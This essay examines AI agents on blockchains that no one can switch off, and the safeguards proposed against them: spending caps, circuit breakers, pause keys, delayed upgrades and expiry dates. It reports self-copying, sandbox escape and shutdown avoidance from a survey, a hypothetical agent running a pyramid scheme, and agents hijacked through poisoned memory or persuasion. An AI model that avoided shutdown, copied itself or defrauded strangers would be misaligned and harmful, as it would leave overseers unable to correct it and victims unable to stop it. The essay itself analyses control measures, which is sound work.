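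Builders gave up the off switch mainly because they distrusted people. Promoters of a cryptocurrency often sell their own tokens suddenly and leave other holders with the loss. One developer said that people trust agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Another asked how else depositors could know that an agent had no back door. Others did not want any single company to be able to edit or manipulate an agent. There was also a practical reason: an agent can keep applying a group's policy after the people who wrote the policy have left, and it can make payments at night without anyone having to get up to sign them.

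These motives do not all require the same design. To stop a promoter from selling the tokens, builders only need to ensure that no person can spend them, even if somebody can still halt the agent. Removing the power to halt it protects users from an operator who would stop the agent to censor it or demand a ransom. Hu and colleagues do not separate the two dangers. They write that a kill switch defeats the purpose of such a system because it keeps a human in control.

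They see a dilemma, because the hosting requires no trust in any person but the model running there is unreliable. It can produce falsehoods, and strangers can plant ideas in its memory. One interviewee recalled that adversaries had filled a Spore.fun agent's feed with posts about a token until the agent mistook the token for its own. On an ordinary server, the operator could have deleted the false memory, but hardware built to shut out dishonest operators also prevents honest ones from making repairs. Another interviewee said that agents on their app had published material that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete it.

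Hu and colleagues overstate the dilemma when they write that whoever launches such an agent cannot shut it down, because most current agents still depend on outside data and services. The dilemma is more serious when an agent needs to be corrected rather than stopped. The makers of tee_hee_he, for example, could cut its power but not repair it.

Some participants wanted people to keep a role. In his talk, Buterin described AI "as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", and one interviewee proposed human counsellors who could veto unusual or risky actions. Hu and colleagues favour rules built into shared protocols. They discuss one proposal, Know Your Agent, that would give each agent a registered identity and a record of its conduct. A computing network could restrict or expel agents with bad records, which would give the network, and whoever kept the records, an off switch.

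### An agent to carry out a dead person's will

Botao Amber Hu, who led the interview study, later co-wrote the paper that most plainly expresses the wish for an agent that answers to nobody. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that would start up when a person's death is confirmed, take over money the person had set aside, and carry out their will indefinitely, "overridable by no custodian".

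The project is speculative design, a convincing imitation of a future service built to learn how people would use it. Visitors to its website draft a will in a long interview with an AI and then watch a simulated agent carry it out, but the wills never take effect. One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones. Another regretted a past wrong and asked whether an agent could keep paying people back after their death.

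Under the imagined rules, people can revise their wills while they are alive, and any authenticated sign of life defeats a claim that they have died. At death, the will can no longer be changed and the money passes to the agent instead of an heir. The agent never spends more than its investments earn, so it could last for generations. It may switch to newer models, but it must follow the will.

Existing ways of acting after death all rely on the living. Hu and Long give the example of Franz Kafka, who trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, which is why people can read *The Trial*. An AI agent that faithfully followed Kafka's instructions would have burned it. "Trust was the safety valve," Hu and Long write, because an executor could adapt old instructions to circumstances that the dead person did not foresee. An agent removes that freedom, which protects the person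 who makes the will from a disobedient executor but leaves everyone else without the safeguard.

The design lets people name in their wills who may terminate the agent, such as a group of descendants, a court or a community by vote. Anyone who does so has appointed custodians after all, although their only power is to end the agent. If the will names nobody, descendants whom the agent harms have no agreed way to end it.

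### The arguments for and against

The case for giving up control is strongest when strangers pool their money under simple rules. Anyone who can change those rules is a danger to the others, because that person may be dishonest, a thief may steal their key, or a government may order them to block a lawful payment. Users can read the contract's code, or pay an expert to read it, but they have no way to test a stranger's honesty. A builder who destroys the admin key may therefore remove the biggest risk users face.

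However, an obvious error may be impossible to correct. After the Parity accident in 2017, the owners knew what had gone wrong and the company wanted to fix it, but the money stayed frozen.

This objection is much stronger when an agent runs on a language model. A contract always gives the same result for the same inputs and ledger state, so people can examine it before they rely on it. In one of the talks that Hu and colleagues transcribed, Tomasz Stanczak, founder of the software company Nethermind, described code as strict and almost free of mistakes, while agents hallucinate and make surprising decisions. People can learn little from an agent's code about how its model will respond to future messages. Sealing the agent guarantees which program runs, but not how it will behave. By giving up the off switch, its users therefore gain less than a contract's users do, and they are more likely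 to need one.

The argument from protection also depends on who bears the losses. People who deposit money with a sealed agent have accepted a risk, but people it defames or defrauds have not. The argument therefore works well for a simple contract used by willing depositors, but badly for a model with broad powers to affect strangers.

### A pyramid scheme that outlasts its promoter

In the position paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, first released in 2025, Bill Marino and Ari Juels name three routes to harm that they consider new. The IC3 survey gives similar warnings, but Juels co-edited it, so the two sources are not fully independent.

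- **Autonomy:** an agent can make payments and publish contracts without a bank that could refuse.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may be unable to connect a harmful address with a particular agent, or to tell whether an agent or a person is behind it.
- **Automaticity:** a contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers may work for an agent that they have no other reason to trust.

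Marino and Juels call these routes new because they do not arise when agents use ordinary money, although human criminals already use all three. An agent could also end up using them without anyone intending it. In the paper's main example, a hypothetical, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Withholding a wallet would not rule this out, because an agent might learn to use public blockchain software by itself.

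A pyramid scheme pays earlier members with later members' money. Suppose each new member pays 1 ether. The contract sends 0.1 ether to the agent and uses the rest to pay members 2 ether each, in the order they joined. After 100 people have joined, the agent has 10 ether, 45 members have received 2 ether each, and 55 have received nothing.

If the agent's host switches it off, the agent stops advertising the scheme and can't spend its 10 ether, but the contract keeps working. Once the network has recorded the code, each new member's transaction runs it without any action by its author. If another 100 people join, the contract pays 45 more members and sends another 10 ether to an address that nobody is using. The number of people who have received nothing rises from 55 to 110. Members still waiting for their money have a reason to recruit others, so the scheme may not need the agent's advertising.

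Switching off the agent first could make matters worse. If the agent had the only copy of an admin key that can pause the contract, and kept it in an enclave's working memory, cutting the power would erase the key and with it the only easy way to stop the scheme. Investigators might have to persuade the agent to use the key, much as p0pular.eth persuaded Freysa to pay out its prize.

Marino and Juels write that accounts on a blockchain "can never be frozen", which is too strong. Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that the issuers of major stablecoins can freeze funds, that Ethereum has reversed events at least once, and that some contracts contain "escape hatches". If the scheme collected a stablecoin instead of ether, the issuer could stop its payouts by freezing the funds.

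The agent in the example then uses its profits to offer a bounty for a crime. Unlike the pyramid scheme, the bounty contract has a point where someone could intervene, because it has to check whether its conditions have been met. Allen and colleagues describe contracts that would do this by querying a language model through an outside service called an oracle. They suggest that the oracle's model should refuse such requests. The model would need the contract's code as well as the question, because the question alone may look harmless. This safeguard would fail if someone set up an oracle that answered everything. It would not affect the pyramid scheme, whose contract only has to count deposits.

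### The IC3 survey's unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues define unstoppable autonomous agents as autonomous agents that "cannot be shut down". These agents may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release one deliberately, perhaps to do harm, or an agent that provides an ordinary service might escape its sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in) and copy itself.

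The survey's first reason for concern is that agents' abilities are improving rapidly. It cites METR, a research group that tests AI models, which found that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In other experiments, models made a second running copy of themselves on the same machine. Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited previously unknown software flaws without help.

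Allen and colleagues also warn that an agent could do harm even if its maker meant well, because the rewards used in training often fail to capture exactly what people want. Many goals are also easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so agents with very different purposes might all seek money and try to avoid shutdown. AI researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

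All this evidence is about what agents can do or might try to do, and none of it shows that anyone has made an agent that nobody can stop. The survey reports that models still failed to copy themselves onto outside servers. The definition also doesn't specify who is trying to shut the agent down. A host might be able to stop an agent that its maker can't, or an agent's hosts might be able to stop it only by acting together.

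The survey's open research question is more specific: what technical and institutional means could reliably detect and shut down such agents on decentralized infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene? Detection may be as hard as shutdown, because hosts can act together only if they know they are serving the same agent and agree that it is harmful. If an agent runs copies on a hundred hosts, each host may see only a single customer that pays on time.

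### Limits on spending and speed

Allen and colleagues argue that a bad reputation is too weak a restraint on agents, because an agent earns one only after doing harm, and blockchain payments are final. They recommend limits that apply before harm happens and automatic stops that interrupt unusual behaviour. Marino and Juels add that builders will often have to install safeguards before an agent gains access to a blockchain.

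Such measures can reduce the damage from faults and manipulation, but someone who releases a harmful agent on purpose can leave them out. An agent that can rewrite its own software might also remove them, so a spending limit works best in a separate contract that holds the agent's money.

A spending cap limits how much the contract will pay out at once or over a period. A cap of 1 ether per payment would have reduced Freysa's loss to p0pular.eth in 2024. But if the game had continued and the same trick had kept working, 14 payments would have emptied the fund of 13.19 ether.

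A rate limit restricts how often the agent can act. If Freysa had also been limited to one payment a day, emptying the fund would have taken about two weeks. The makers would have had time to notice, but they could have stopped the payments only if they had some power to pause or correct the agent.

If the builder makes these limits permanent, nobody can change them later, which keeps the promise that no person is in charge. But the agent has less freedom and might be unable to prepay for a year of hosting even when that is cheapest. If someone can raise the limits, users again have to trust that person to be honest and to keep their key secure.

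Spending limits also do little to prevent harm that costs almost nothing. The agent could launch the pyramid scheme for just a network fee and collect its profits at a new address that the cap does not cover. Limits on other actions are effective only if they are set close to normal use. X's daily post limit, for example, was far above what the first Spore.fun agent needed.

A circuit breaker automatically suspends an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. Allen and colleagues compare it to the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices move sharply. Someone has to choose what triggers the breaker, and someone or something has to decide when the agent may restart. A person who makes that restart decision has considerable power over the agent, though less than someone who can stop it at will.

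To protect Freysa's fund, a breaker would have had to check each payment before it went out and block, for example, any that exceeded a tenth of the balance. Reacting afterwards would have been too late, because a single payment took everything. Breakers also let outsiders halt an agent if they can provoke it into unusual behaviour.

Spore.fun had a kind of circuit breaker. A developer told Hu and colleagues that the server would stop running an agent if the market value of its token fell for two weeks. This may be the same switch that, according to the case study of Spore.fun, developers could use at will. The first agent kept running after its token's price collapsed, so the rule must have exempted that agent or required a steadier fall. Like a lack of money, the rule would have stopped unpopular agents rather than harmful ones.

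### Pause keys and delayed upgrades

Builders can divide the power to pause an agent or contract among several people so that, for example, four out of seven have to sign. One interviewee suggested that such a group could freeze agents and approve their upgrades. According to Allen and colleagues, many organisations that vote through smart contracts already have security councils, whose members can jointly overturn a vote if they suspect fraud.

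Marino and Juels suggest that some of the signers could be other trusted AI agents. That would make it easier to gather signatures at night, but the agents might all make the same mistake. Allen and colleagues note that prompts which get past one model's safeguards often work on other models.

A pause key would have let its holders stop The DAO's attacker without a hard fork. If the code of the Parity wallets' library had required signatures from four of seven named people from the start, one user could not have destroyed it by accident.

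Requiring more signatures gives better protection against stolen keys but makes it harder to reach enough holders in an emergency. Suppose each of seven holders has a 5% chance of having their key stolen in a given year and a 30% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and that these chances are independent.

| Signatures needed to pause | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that too few holders respond in an emergency |
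|---|---|---|
| Two of seven | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Four of seven | 0.02% | 13% |

A thief who can only pause a contract cannot take its money, so builders could reasonably require two signatures to pause it and four to restart it or change its code.

A pause key contradicts the claim that nobody is in charge more plainly than any of the other safeguards. If the key cannot move money, its holders cannot use it to steal from users, but they can still freeze users' money. A court can order them to do so, and prosecutors might treat them as the people who run the service, as they treated Tornado Cash's developers.

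In a delayed upgrade, the key holders decide on a change to the code, but a timelock delays it so that users can withdraw their money first. If owners of the Parity wallets could have switched their wallets to a new library after a seven-day delay, the ether frozen in November 2017 could have been available again about a week after Parity published a replacement.

The same delay would have been harmful that July, when thieves were emptying other Parity wallets and the owners needed an immediate repair. A pause key could protect funds during the delay by stopping all payments until the new code took effect.

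Advance notice also reaches attackers. If Spore.fun's developers had announced their defences against snipers a week ahead, ordinary buyers could have objected, but the snipers would also have had a week to prepare. A delay protects only people who can leave. If an agent is posting lies about someone, that person has nothing to withdraw and has to wait longer for a correction.

With a delayed upgrade, somebody is still in charge of the code, but cannot change it secretly or overnight.

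### Expiry dates

A contract with an expiry date checks the date whenever someone calls it. After that date it can refuse new deposits while still allowing withdrawals. If it blocked withdrawals too, it would trap its users' money, as the Parity accident did. If the builder makes the date permanent, the expiry takes effect without anyone triggering it, and nobody can prevent it.

Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its pools in 2020. If the pools had closed to new deposits a year later, that would have been before the thefts the US Treasury named when it sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022. Anyone could have published new pools with the same code, but someone would have had to decide to do so each year, knowing more each time about who was using them. Lawful users would have lost some privacy because each new pool would have started with few deposits to hide among.

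Like tee_hee_he's seven-day timer, an expiry date doesn't help in an emergency that happens before that date. It is also a weaker safeguard for agents than for contracts, because an agent that can copy itself or edit its code may be able to leave the date out of the next version.

A fixed expiry date leaves nobody in charge, but builders have to give up the promise that the system will last. If a group can extend the date, its members decide at each renewal whether the system keeps running.

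Hu and Long point out that the common law restricted how long a private trust could last, to keep the dead from governing indefinitely. The agent they imagine has no such limit unless the person making the will includes one.
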